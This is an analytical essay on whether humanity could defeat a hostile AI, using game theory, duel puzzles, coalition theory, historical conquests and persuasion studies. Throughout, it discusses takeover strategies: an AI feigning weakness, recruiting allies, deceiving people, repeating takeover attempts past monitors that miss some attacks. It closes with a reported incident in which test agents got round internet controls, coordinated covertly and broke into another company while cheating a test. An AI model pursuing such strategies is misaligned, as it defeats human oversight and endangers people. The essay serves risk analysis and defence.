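Copying is a more serious obstacle. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technologies developed elsewhere, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew on American training methods for its R1 model. Companies would also want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. The robots built in those factories would belong largely to other countries. Forethought concludes that a leader probably could outgrow everyone else, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

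A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought copying would help followers less than claimed, because spies and leaks work at an ordinary human pace. If the leader were making progress a hundred times faster than usual, a secret that took two years to leak would leave followers about 200 years behind at the old rate of progress. This is a good objection to expecting past rates of catch-up to continue. But followers could also use AI to copy faster, especially if the leader sold them access to it.

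*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower under thousands of assumptions. In some cases, the gap closes because the follower copies the leader and the leader has difficulty expanding quickly. In others, even a modest lead grows until the follower can't catch up. Self-improving AI can cause this, but so can ordinary reinvestment, in which the leader earns more from its AI, buys more hardware and uses it to earn still more. The follower can do the most to prevent this while the gap is small.

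Sytsma adds in a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that matching the leader's models might not be enough. DeepSeek's success narrowed the gap in capability, but a country with an equally good model could still lack the computers to run it widely.

Sytsma assumes that AI systems work reliably for their owners, and Forethought leaves out military intervention. Their results therefore can't settle whether a hostile AI would outgrow humanity. Such an AI would probably begin with far fewer resources than a country has, and governments might attack it once they noticed its growth.

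Forethought considers a closer case, in which a single company has temporarily gained control of nearly all of the world's most capable AI but owns only $1 trillion of machines, buildings and other physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would pass that total in nine months. If it doubled every year, as Forethought estimated for the period soon after AI could do all human work, this would take almost nine years, and its rivals would probably have caught up in AI by then. Forethought later added that faster doubling had become more plausible, because AI might improve a great deal before the company began to build.

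Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever first collected much of the rest could end up with far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. Rivals might catch up with a leader once its growth slowed, but perhaps not if it had already claimed the solar system's resources.

### Could people use the AI's own strategy?

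If people could copy the AI's way of growing, they wouldn't have to invent a better one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explored this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much.

The name comes from game theory. In a symmetrical game where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

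If the assumption holds, people who start with 90 per cent of the world's resources should keep about 90 per cent of the influence, because they could invest as well as the AI and grow as fast. In the gambler's ruin, this would lower the AI's chance of winning each round to one half and its chance of taking everything to 10 per cent.

People can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Trustworthy AI systems of their own could help, but Wei Dai objected in the comments on Christiano's post that such systems might defer to people's mistakes. An AI that always respected its users' short-term wishes could lose ground to one that pursued its own long-term goals without that limit.

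Christiano answered that a user could give an AI a broader instruction than starting a particular business. For example, the user could ask it to gain resources and make sure the user stayed in control of them. But he also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Some strategies also work only for whoever uses them first. If an AI could disable people's defences in a single surprise attack, people could not copy the strategy afterwards. To use it themselves, they would have to attack first, which would require knowing that the AI was hostile.

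### Is a slight edge enough?

The forum essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI could take power just by making slightly better decisions than people, consistently and in nearly every area. Its advantages would build on one another until people no longer controlled what happened. The AI wouldn't need to improve itself explosively or discover anything extraordinary.

The essay's example is a team video game, loosely based on *Dota 2*, with ratings from 0 to about 14,000. A player who gains 1,500 points raises their team's odds of winning from 1:1 to 3:1. The best players are about eight such steps above an average one, so multiplying the odds gives:

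3^8 = 6,561 to 1

This is a good example of a very large advantage. Each step alone raises the chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, and eight steps equal roughly 1,500 Elo points in chess, which is like the gap between a strong club player and a complete beginner.

A slight edge is reliable only over many rounds. A player who wins 51 per cent of independent rounds has only a 58 per cent chance of winning the majority of 101. The chance rises to 74 per cent over 1,001 rounds and 98 per cent over 10,001. If a conflict depended on a few dozen important decisions, an AI that was only slightly better would often lose, even without a handicap.

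The essay also defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. This makes it true by definition that an AI more intelligent than all of humanity would get its way, whatever resources people had. The definition doesn't show that an AI better than people at research, planning and persuasion would be more intelligent in this sense, and the handicap argument disputes that it would be.

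The argument that small advantages compound is more convincing for an economy than for a war. An AI system that runs companies could make thousands of decisions a day, and a small improvement in each could add up quickly if it reinvested the profits. Most of those decisions would risk little, and competitors would have no reason to treat any one of them as an attack.

For small advantages to compound over many decisions, the decisions would have to be reasonably independent. Thousands of copies of the same system might all make the same mistake, and an opponent who found it could exploit it repeatedly, as Kellin Pelrine did against a much stronger Go program.

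## What changes when humanity is many players instead of one?

Chess, the gambler's ruin and Lanchester's equations all have two sides, so anything that weakens one side helps the other. With three or more players this is no longer true. Two weak players can combine against a strong one, and a player can lose because everyone else attacked it first. A conflict over AI would probably have many players, since humanity is divided into about two hundred governments and many companies, several of which build leading AI models.

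Two mathematical results that apply to chess also depend on there being only two players. Zermelo's theorem doesn't carry over to three-player games, where it may be that no player can force any outcome, because the other two can combine against whoever is ahead. The second result is that in an evenly matched two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average. With several opponents, that player can lose steadily if the opponents' moves happen to help one another.

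### The three-way duel

A puzzle that Futility Closet (2010) sets shows how badly the best player can do. Red, Black and Gray fire in turn, in that order, until one is left. Red hits one time in three, Black hits two times in three, and Gray never misses. Red's best first shot is into the air:

1. Red misses on purpose.
2. Black fires at Gray, because Gray would otherwise shoot Black, the more dangerous of the two opponents.
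3. If Black hits, which happens two times in three, Red has the first shot in a duel with Black. Red wins that duel with probability (1/3) / (1 − 2/3 × 1/3) = 3/7.
4. If Black misses, Gray shoots Black. Red then has one shot at Gray and a 1 in 3 chance of hitting.

Red's chance of surviving is therefore:

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63

Red, the worst shot, has a 40 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 38 per cent for Black and 22 per cent for Gray, the perfect shot. Red's chance would have fallen to 31 per cent if Red had aimed at Gray, and to 26 per cent if Red had aimed at Black, because hitting either opponent gives the other the first shot at Red.

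Gray would beat either opponent more often than not if turns were random and the third player stayed away. Some of Gray's trouble in the puzzle comes from firing last, so it helps to see what happens without a fixed order. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, analyse a version in which chance decides who fires next. Each player then does best by aiming at the better of the two opponents. With hit rates a, b and c, from best to worst, the best shot survives with probability:

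a² / ((a + b + c) × (a + c))

Here a / (a + b + c) is the chance that the best shot scores the first hit, and a / (a + c) is the chance of then winning the duel with the worst shot. The table compares several versions.

| Rules | Worst shot | Middle | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rates 1/3, 2/3 and 1, worst fires first | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Same hit rates, random order | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| Hit rates 0.5, 0.8 and 1, random order | 36% | 35% | 29% |
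| As above, but a hit converts a player instead of removing them | 23% | 38% | 39% |

With a random order, Gray is the favourite again, though Gray's chance of winning is much lower than the 60 per cent it would be against Black alone. The best shot is the least likely to win only when the others are fairly close in skill. In the last row, Amengual and Toral treat the players as people with different opinions, and a "hit" wins someone over. The most persuasive player then does best, because each success adds to that player's side. An AI that could recruit its opponents would benefit in the same way.

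A large gap in skill can also protect the strongest player, but only if there are few opponents. Suppose a player who never misses faces opponents who each hit 10 per cent of the time, and a randomly chosen player fires each shot. If there are two opponents and both aim at the strongest player, that player survives 76 per cent of the time. With ten opponents, the survival rate falls to 1.5 per cent, though it would be 39 per cent if the ten came forward one at a time.

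Being the best player can be such a disadvantage that a player would choose to be weaker. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* describes a three-way duel with a random firing order. Before it starts, the players choose their own hit rates in turn, each knowing the earlier choices. The first picks 50 per cent, the second picks 100, and the third picks slightly less than 50. The third player, now the worst shot, has the best chance of winning, at about 42 per cent. An AI in a similar contest wouldn't have to give up any ability, because it could pretend to be weaker.

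### Kingmakers and minimum winning coalitions

A kingmaker is a player who cannot win but can decide which of the others does. Suppose three parties hold 48, 47 and 5 of the 100 seats in a parliament. The smallest cannot govern alone, but either of the larger parties can govern with its support. The one-seat gap between the larger parties may then matter less than which leader the small party trusts.

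In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that players who divide a fixed prize will form a minimum winning coalition, one just large enough to win. Any further partner would take a share of the prize without making victory more likely. For example, if three parties hold 48, 47 and 5 seats in a parliament of 100, the party with 47 would hold 90 per cent of its coalition's seats if it joined the smallest party, but only 49 per cent if it joined the largest. Riker expected coalitions to be somewhat bigger in practice, because people who aren't sure of each other's strength want a margin of safety.

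When humanity is many players, the size of its lead depends on how many of them oppose the AI. Suppose an AI has 10 of the world's 100 units of resources and nine human groups have 10 each. The lead is nine to one only if all nine groups fight the AI. If four stay neutral and two help the AI, each side has 30 units and the handicap is gone. If five groups joined the AI, their coalition would have a majority, and those five might expect to do well at the expense of the other four.

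The groups would be badly mistaken if the AI planned to dispose of them too. Riker assumes that partners receive their share, and people have little reason to join a coalition that will destroy them. A visibly dominant and hostile AI should therefore drive people together, just as Gray's accuracy makes Gray everyone's target. An AI that seems weak or merely useful could instead divide them, since two governments that fear each other more than they fear the AI may compete to give it work.

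Within two years, the Soviet Union both cooperated with Germany and joined an alliance against it. In 1939 the two countries signed a pact and divided Poland. After Germany invaded in 1941, the Soviet Union fought alongside Britain and later the United States, although all three had distrusted one another for decades. The alliance won, but it formed only once the danger was impossible to ignore, and by then Germany controlled most of continental Europe.

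### What the conquistadors' allies did

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI Impacts, makes the best-known historical argument about AI and alliances. It describes three conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

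Kokotajlo argued against the idea that an AI starting in a single laboratory would need godlike technology to overcome the rest of the world. In his view, conquerors such as Cortés and Pizarro had better weapons and more experience dealing with foreign peoples, but neither advantage was overwhelming. They also fought other Spaniards. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war.

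The conquistadors won partly by gaining allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process that can start small. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, and a defeated rival can become one of them. He imagines an AI takeover as a fight between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and the advisers end up in charge of it.

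Historians give the allies an even larger role. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the people of Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had failed to absorb for decades, first fought the Spaniards and then joined them. They supplied food, local knowledge, a refuge and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. Carballo writes that the conquest would have been impossible without such allies. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the story that a few Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

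In terms of the duel, Tlaxcala aimed at the strongest player it could see. This wasn't foolish, but Tlaxcala misjudged the Spanish. States in central Mexico usually taxed the peoples they defeated and left local rulers in place, so the allies expected only a change of overlord. Spain then ruled much more directly. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century, which was more than most of its neighbours got.

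The main objection to Kokotajlo's argument, raised by one reader, is that smallpox and other Old World diseases were mostly responsible for the conquests because they killed rulers and broke up armies. The reader added that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century because Africans were already immune to those diseases. In response, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests may need a time of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three history books. He points out that disease played no part in Afonso's success.

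Afonso's case has another explanation, though. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that early European expansion owed little to new military methods. Europeans found local allies and, above all, deferred to powerful states they couldn't have beaten. In *Empires of the Weak*, he adds that Europeans, including the Portuguese, won control of the sea largely by default, because the strongest states in Asia and Africa cared mostly about land.

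So these conquests are mainly evidence that a lead in resources can disappear when the people who hold it are already enemies. They are poor evidence that a small, clever force can overcome a lead of a thousand to one, because the conquerors had allies who greatly outnumbered them. A hostile AI that was useful to each of several rivals could exploit the same weakness, and the rivals might understand its aims even less well than Tlaxcala understood Spain's. But it couldn't count on an epidemic or a civil war at the right moment, and Kokotajlo's talk mentions perhaps a dozen other Spanish expeditions that found little and starved.

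### AI in games with more than two players

Programs have been beating people at multiplayer games for several years. In 2019 Pluribus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat leading professionals over 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, playing five of them at a time. Pluribus had learned by playing against copies of itself and didn't adjust to particular opponents. With more than two players, equilibrium play doesn't guarantee that a player will avoid losing on average, but the result suggests this mattered little in practice. However, the rules of poker forbid players to cooperate, so the professionals couldn't team up against the program.

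Diplomacy is a much better test because players can hardly win it alone. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time, and nothing makes them keep their promises. In 2022 Meta entered its program Cicero in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was more than twice theirs, and it finished in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game.

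Meta didn't tell the other players that Cicero was a program, so they had no reason to unite against it. Cicero's success also came more from tactics than from negotiation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games and found that Cicero usually outplayed people but was worse at deception and persuasion.

General-purpose language models now play Diplomacy without special training. In June 2025 Alex Duffy, of the media company Every, published the results of games between models from several companies. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when OpenAI's o3 secretly formed a coalition to stop it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 left Gemini's side after o3 offered a four-way draw, which the rules of that contest didn't allow. Then o3 betrayed Claude and won.

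The leader lost because it appeared to be ahead, and its ally lost because it trusted the player who had warned it. This game is only one illustration, but it fits both halves of the theory. Google extended this kind of testing in early 2026 by adding Werewolf to its public Game Arena. In Werewolf, a few players hide their identity while the rest try to vote them out. Most of these games pit models against each other, so they don't show whether a model could win people over.

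### Recruiting people by conversation

Recent experiments on persuasion measure that ability more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something neutral, elite debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance.

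When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence per person, while professional canvassers from a British fundraising company raised them by 6.6 pence. The company had raised money for that charity for years.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied debaters who had spent about eight hours training with the AI that had beaten them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell which speakers were making things up.

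Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. An AI that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to its supporters, which a popular chatbot does anyway.

Covert persuasion worked much less well than open argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom were given a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Chatbots can't make people sit through an openly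 persuasive conversation, so the researchers think survey experiments exaggerate the danger to democracy.

These results are somewhat reassuring about an AI that has to hide its purpose. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and finds no evidence that AI's success in studies has carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects influence to be harder to achieve than persuasion in a test. A hostile AI could use both what Simon calls persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, and what he calls manipulation, which relies on deceiving them.

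Recruiting an ally is also a different task from changing someone's opinion. Tlaxcala didn't need persuading that the Aztecs were its enemies. An AI could look for people who already wanted something it could provide, such as money, military help or an advantage over a competitor, and it might need only a few of them in the right positions. An average opinion shift of one point is weak evidence about whether an AI could find such people.

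### Would people act together?

Even people who agree about a danger may not act on it. Suppose each of ten governments can switch off some of its AI systems. Each government that does so loses 3 units of benefit but makes every government, including itself, safer by an amount worth 1. If all ten act, each gains 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. But a government that leaves the job to the other nine gains 9 and loses nothing. Without an enforceable agreement, each government has a reason to wait for the others.

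Competition between companies can have a similar effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of disaster if one of them succeeds rises. Above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects success to leave it worse off. The model illustrates a danger in these incentives but does not measure any real company.

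Anthropic's delay in late 2026 shows how little one company can do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), with a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. Anthropic continued its smaller experiments during the delay, and its competitors kept working.

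A joint delay would presumably achieve more, but companies that arrange one may be breaking the law. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed to slow down by publicly supporting the idea (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work could go ahead without an exemption.

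The lawsuit shows that rules written for ordinary business can hinder a common defence, though it doesn't show that an agreement existed or that a court would forbid one. Governments could change those rules quickly in an emergency, but only if they agreed that it was an emergency.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes several imagined disasters that begin with people failing to agree. In one, robotics companies become able to supply and defend themselves while parties in each country disagree about what to do. Legislatures decide nothing, a company strikes back at foreign spy drones without permission, and fighting spreads between companies and governments until one company releases a biological weapon. No AI plans these events. The scenario is a story rather than a forecast, but each step relies on a familiar kind of disagreement.

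However, humanity might not need to be united. Riker's idea applies to defence as well, and a small coalition may be enough to stop an AI. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States make most of those chips. A handful of governments could therefore cut off the supply of new hardware without the agreement of the other 190 or so. It would be harder for them to switch off the chips already in use, which belong to owners in many countries.

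### Would the AIs be united?

An AI could benefit from division among people, but people could benefit as much from division among AIs. Several companies train leading models, and their systems might have different goals, so a hidden AI might have rivals willing to expose it.

A thought experiment in *The polarity problem* assumes that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, and compares one AGI that defeats all others with a large population of AGIs. With a single AGI, people have a 10 per cent chance of a friendly one. With n independent AGIs, the chance of at least one friendly AGI is:

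1 − 0.9^n

If each AGI independently has a one in ten chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65 per cent for ten AGIs and 88 per cent for twenty. But on average nine in ten would still be unfriendly, so people would depend on the friendly minority. That minority might decide the outcome if the other AGIs were evenly divided, but otherwise it might be helpless. The percentages also assume that the AGIs are independent, and a million copies of one model, or several models with similar training, could all turn out the same way.

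Copies of one model might cooperate much more easily than people do, because they would have the same knowledge and perhaps the same goals, and each could predict fairly well what the others would do. But a shared design doesn't guarantee shared goals. Two copies that each have the goal of keeping themselves running, or of controlling the same data centre, are rivals even though they have the same kind of goal.

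Kokotajlo expects AIs to coordinate well enough to take over even while they compete fiercely, as the conquistadors did. The random-order duel shows how much such coordination would help. If Gray and Black agree to shoot Red first, with the original hit rates of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, Red's chance of surviving drops from 29 per cent to 6. Gray's rises from 38 to 50, and Black's from 33 to 44. If the two better shots are AIs and the worst is humanity, both AIs gain from the agreement.

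Black and Gray can each also gain by breaking their agreement. If Black keeps to it and Gray secretly aims at Black, Gray's chance rises to about 58 per cent. If Black cheats instead, Black's chance rises to 53 per cent. The agreement therefore holds only if each AI can be sure of the other, so it matters a great deal whether AIs can make binding commitments that people can't. Without such commitments, each AI's best move is to deal with the other first, and humanity is protected, as Red is, by being the least dangerous player.

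The history of colonial rivalry supports both possibilities. In 1900 eight powers, most of them European and several of them bitter rivals, sent a joint force into China to put down the Boxer rising. Most of them were at war with one another within fifteen years, but their rivalry did not protect China in 1900. Siam, now Thailand, fared better. It lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France each promised to keep its troops out of the centre of the country so that the other would do the same. Siam lost a good deal of outlying territory to both but never became a colony.

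## Do an AI and its human opponents need the same thing to win?

In chess, both players win by checkmate and a draw gives each half a point, so their scores always add up to one. A conflict between people and an AI might have asymmetric victory conditions, meaning that the two sides need different outcomes to win. Both could then get what they need, or neither could. How large a lead humanity would need therefore depends on what counts as defeating the AI.

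A small change in the scoring can matter a great deal. Leela's games at rook odds in Jerusalem, which included eight draws, gave it a rating advantage of 155 points over its opponents. That advantage would have been 57 points if draws had counted as wins for its opponents, and 286 if they had counted as wins for Leela.

### What each side might need

An AI's easiest goal is survival, which requires only that one copy keeps running or stays in storage where someone could run it later. Escaping control is harder because people must also be unable to switch it off or retrain it. For lasting control, the AI would have to make the important decisions itself and permanently prevent people from regaining that power, which human extinction would do.

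People's goals vary as well. Shutdown means no copy of the AI is left. Containment allows the AI to exist as long as it can't spread or do serious harm. Continued control means people still run their societies and can correct or replace any AI they use.

| The AI's goal | People's goal | What the AI needs in order to win | Who wins if neither side can finish the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Shutdown | One copy that people miss | The AI |
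| Survival | Containment | People who stop short of destroying it | Both |
| Escape | Containment | A base beyond people's reach, with room to grow | The AI, if it can keep growing |
| Lasting control | Continued control | More power than everyone who would resist it, permanently | People, for as long as it lasts |
| Extinction | Survival | A way to reach every isolated group and to manage without people | People |

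Containing an AI can be far easier than shutting it down. Suppose people have a 99 per cent chance of finding and switching off each hidden copy of an AI, independently of the others. Their chance of eliminating every copy is 90 per cent if there are ten, 37 per cent if there are 100, and 0.004 per cent if there are 1,000. But even with 1,000 copies, only about ten would be left on average. If those ten couldn't multiply, people would have contained the AI almost completely, despite having almost no chance of shutting it down.

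titotal's missile flying towards a server farm is an answer to an AI in one place, where shutdown and containment are nearly the same thing. Once the AI has spread, people need a much larger lead to achieve the first than the second.

### Who gains from a stalemate?

Kissinger wrote in *The Viet Nam Negotiations* (1969) that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose", whereas a conventional army loses if it does not win. An AI whose only goal is to survive is in the guerrilla's position, because it wins every year that people fail to find it.

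The comparison is less favorable for an AI that wants control, because people can't withdraw from the conflict as the Americans did from Vietnam. While the stalemate lasts, people still run the world and the AI remains in hiding. The AI gains only if it can use the time to grow, or if people get tired of looking for it.

Suppose the AI has a chance a of breaking the stalemate in its favour each year, and people have a chance b of finding and destroying it. If the stalemate lasts until one of these things happens, the AI's chance of winning in the end is:

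a / (a + b)

If a is 2 per cent and b is 6 per cent, the AI eventually wins one time in four. But searching for a hidden AI costs money and disrupts ordinary computing, so people might cut back after a few quiet years. If b then fell to 1 per cent, the AI would win two times in three without having become any stronger. The value of this stalemate therefore depends almost entirely on what both sides do afterwards, unlike a draw in chess, which is always worth half a point.

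### How many attempts does an AI get?

People who expect an AI to win often argue that defenders have to succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Others answer that a hostile AI can fail only once, because people would shut it down after its first failed attempt. Each argument can be right, but in different circumstances.

Suppose an AI makes up to 20 attempts to take over, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent and failure costs the AI nothing, its chance of at least one success is:

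1 − 0.95^20 = 64 per cent

Now suppose that each failure has a chance c of ending the series, because people find the AI and stop it. With p for the chance that an attempt succeeds and n for the maximum number of attempts, the AI's overall chance becomes:

P = p × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p) × (1 − c)

| Chance that a failure ends the series | AI's chance of success in up to 20 attempts |
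|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

When c is 50 per cent, the AI gets fewer than two attempts on average, and raising the limit from 20 attempts to a thousand would make no noticeable difference. Even a 10 per cent risk per failure nearly halves its chance of success.

The value of c depends first on whether people notice a failed attempt. An AI that guesses a password wrongly may leave no trace that anyone looks at. People also have to work out what happened and be able to stop the AI responsible. If they notice 60 per cent of failures and can stop the AI in half of those cases, c is 30 per cent and the AI's overall chance is 15 per cent.

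Learning from failures can help either side. If people learn enough from each failed attempt to halve the chance that the next one works, the AI's overall chance of success is only about 10 per cent, even if nobody catches it. If the AI learns instead, and its chance of success on each attempt rises by one percentage point after each failure, it has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding within 20 attempts.

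The attempts may not be independent, either. If all 20 rely on the same weakness, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the weakness exists, they will all work or all fail, so the AI's overall chance is 5 per cent rather than 64. The defenders' safeguards can also fail together, so checking the same thing repeatedly may add little protection.

According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its own monitor ten times each. The monitor caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. If every attack had been equally easy to catch, we would expect no more than about three of the 40 to get through all ten trials. An AI that finds a method the monitor misses could therefore probably use it again, and adding a different kind of monitor would help more than running the first one twice.

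A hostile AI may get only one attempt because people delete it afterwards, but later models could try again unless people fix whatever made the first one hostile. If developers released ten hostile models over five years, and each made one independent attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues that people are the side that couldn't recover from a failure. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) popularised the idea that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would survive a failure on that try to learn from it. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

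His later essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares the problem to launching space probes. In 1982 engineers sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander on Mars, to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA permanently lost contact with the lander. The mistake had destroyed the engineers' means of correcting mistakes from Earth. An off switch or monitoring system for AI could fail in the same way.

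Yudkowsky's other main example is France in 1940. The French had spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along their borders, and calculated that the Ardennes forest would slow any attack there long enough for troops to arrive. German forces came through faster than the French had expected, and France fell. French soldiers had won and lost many smaller fights, but France couldn't go back to 1929 and build the line differently.

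Germany, however, also had only one try, and its plan worked. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reader asked whether a hostile AI would face the same problem as people. Another replied that each side in a war just has to make fewer mistakes than the other, but doubted that one failed takeover would permanently prevent later ones. People would then be at a disadvantage, because new AIs could keep trying and people would have to survive every attempt.

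France also got a second chance, because other countries kept fighting and liberated it four years later. If an AI defeated all of humanity, humanity would have no allies elsewhere to liberate it. This makes the AI case worse than France's, but only if the AI's victory is complete.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, ties the idea to the first time AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, which here means roughly that they could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Before that point, people can rely partly on what AIs are unable to do. Afterwards, their safety depends on what the AIs choose to do. AIs could get such an advantage in several ways:

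- One AI might be able to take over without help from any other. Carlsmith thinks people could prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system.
- A group of AIs might be able to take over by working together. This is harder to prevent, because people may need powerful AIs to restrain other powerful AIs, and the ones doing the restraining could join in.
- Many AIs might seize power at about the same time without any agreement, for example during a war that made people vulnerable. Stopping AIs from communicating wouldn't prevent this.
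- The same thing might happen over a longer period. People would then have more time to deal with one AI before the next one acted.

Carlsmith doesn't think having only one try is alarming in itself. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water couldn't learn from the mistake if it contained deadly poison, but this is so unlikely that nobody worries. People also landed on the moon at the first attempt, after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. The dispute is about whether testing weaker AIs is similar enough to running an AI that could take over.

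There may not be a single decisive moment to prepare for. Carlsmith notes that successive AIs might each have a somewhat better chance of taking over. If five tried, with chances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 per cent, there would be a 28 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But the first few would very probably fail, and people could learn from those failures if they noticed them.

### Would warning shots allow people to correct course?

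A warning shot is a failure that reveals a danger but leaves people able to respond. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader quotes Christiano's view that experiments and trial and error will teach people a lot about alignment. The reader also quotes the AI researcher Sam Marks, who thinks AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, adds that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they expect a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one powerful enough to be a point of no return. If abilities grow gradually, lessons from one generation of AIs should help with the next.

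Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn something from weaker systems but doubts that they will learn enough. An AI waiting for a better moment would behave well in the meantime, and lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you could trust them with a billion. This is a strong objection to relying on good behaviour in tests but a weaker one to relying on warning shots, because an AI that breaks the rules while people are still in charge has given them real evidence. However, the most patient AIs might never provide any.

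In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that shared discoveries on an improvised message board and divided up the work, although most were supposed to work alone. They were mainly trying to cheat on a difficult test, and a few refused to take part.

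OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop them. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and gaining internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise what was going on. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training, isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. It estimates that the improved monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

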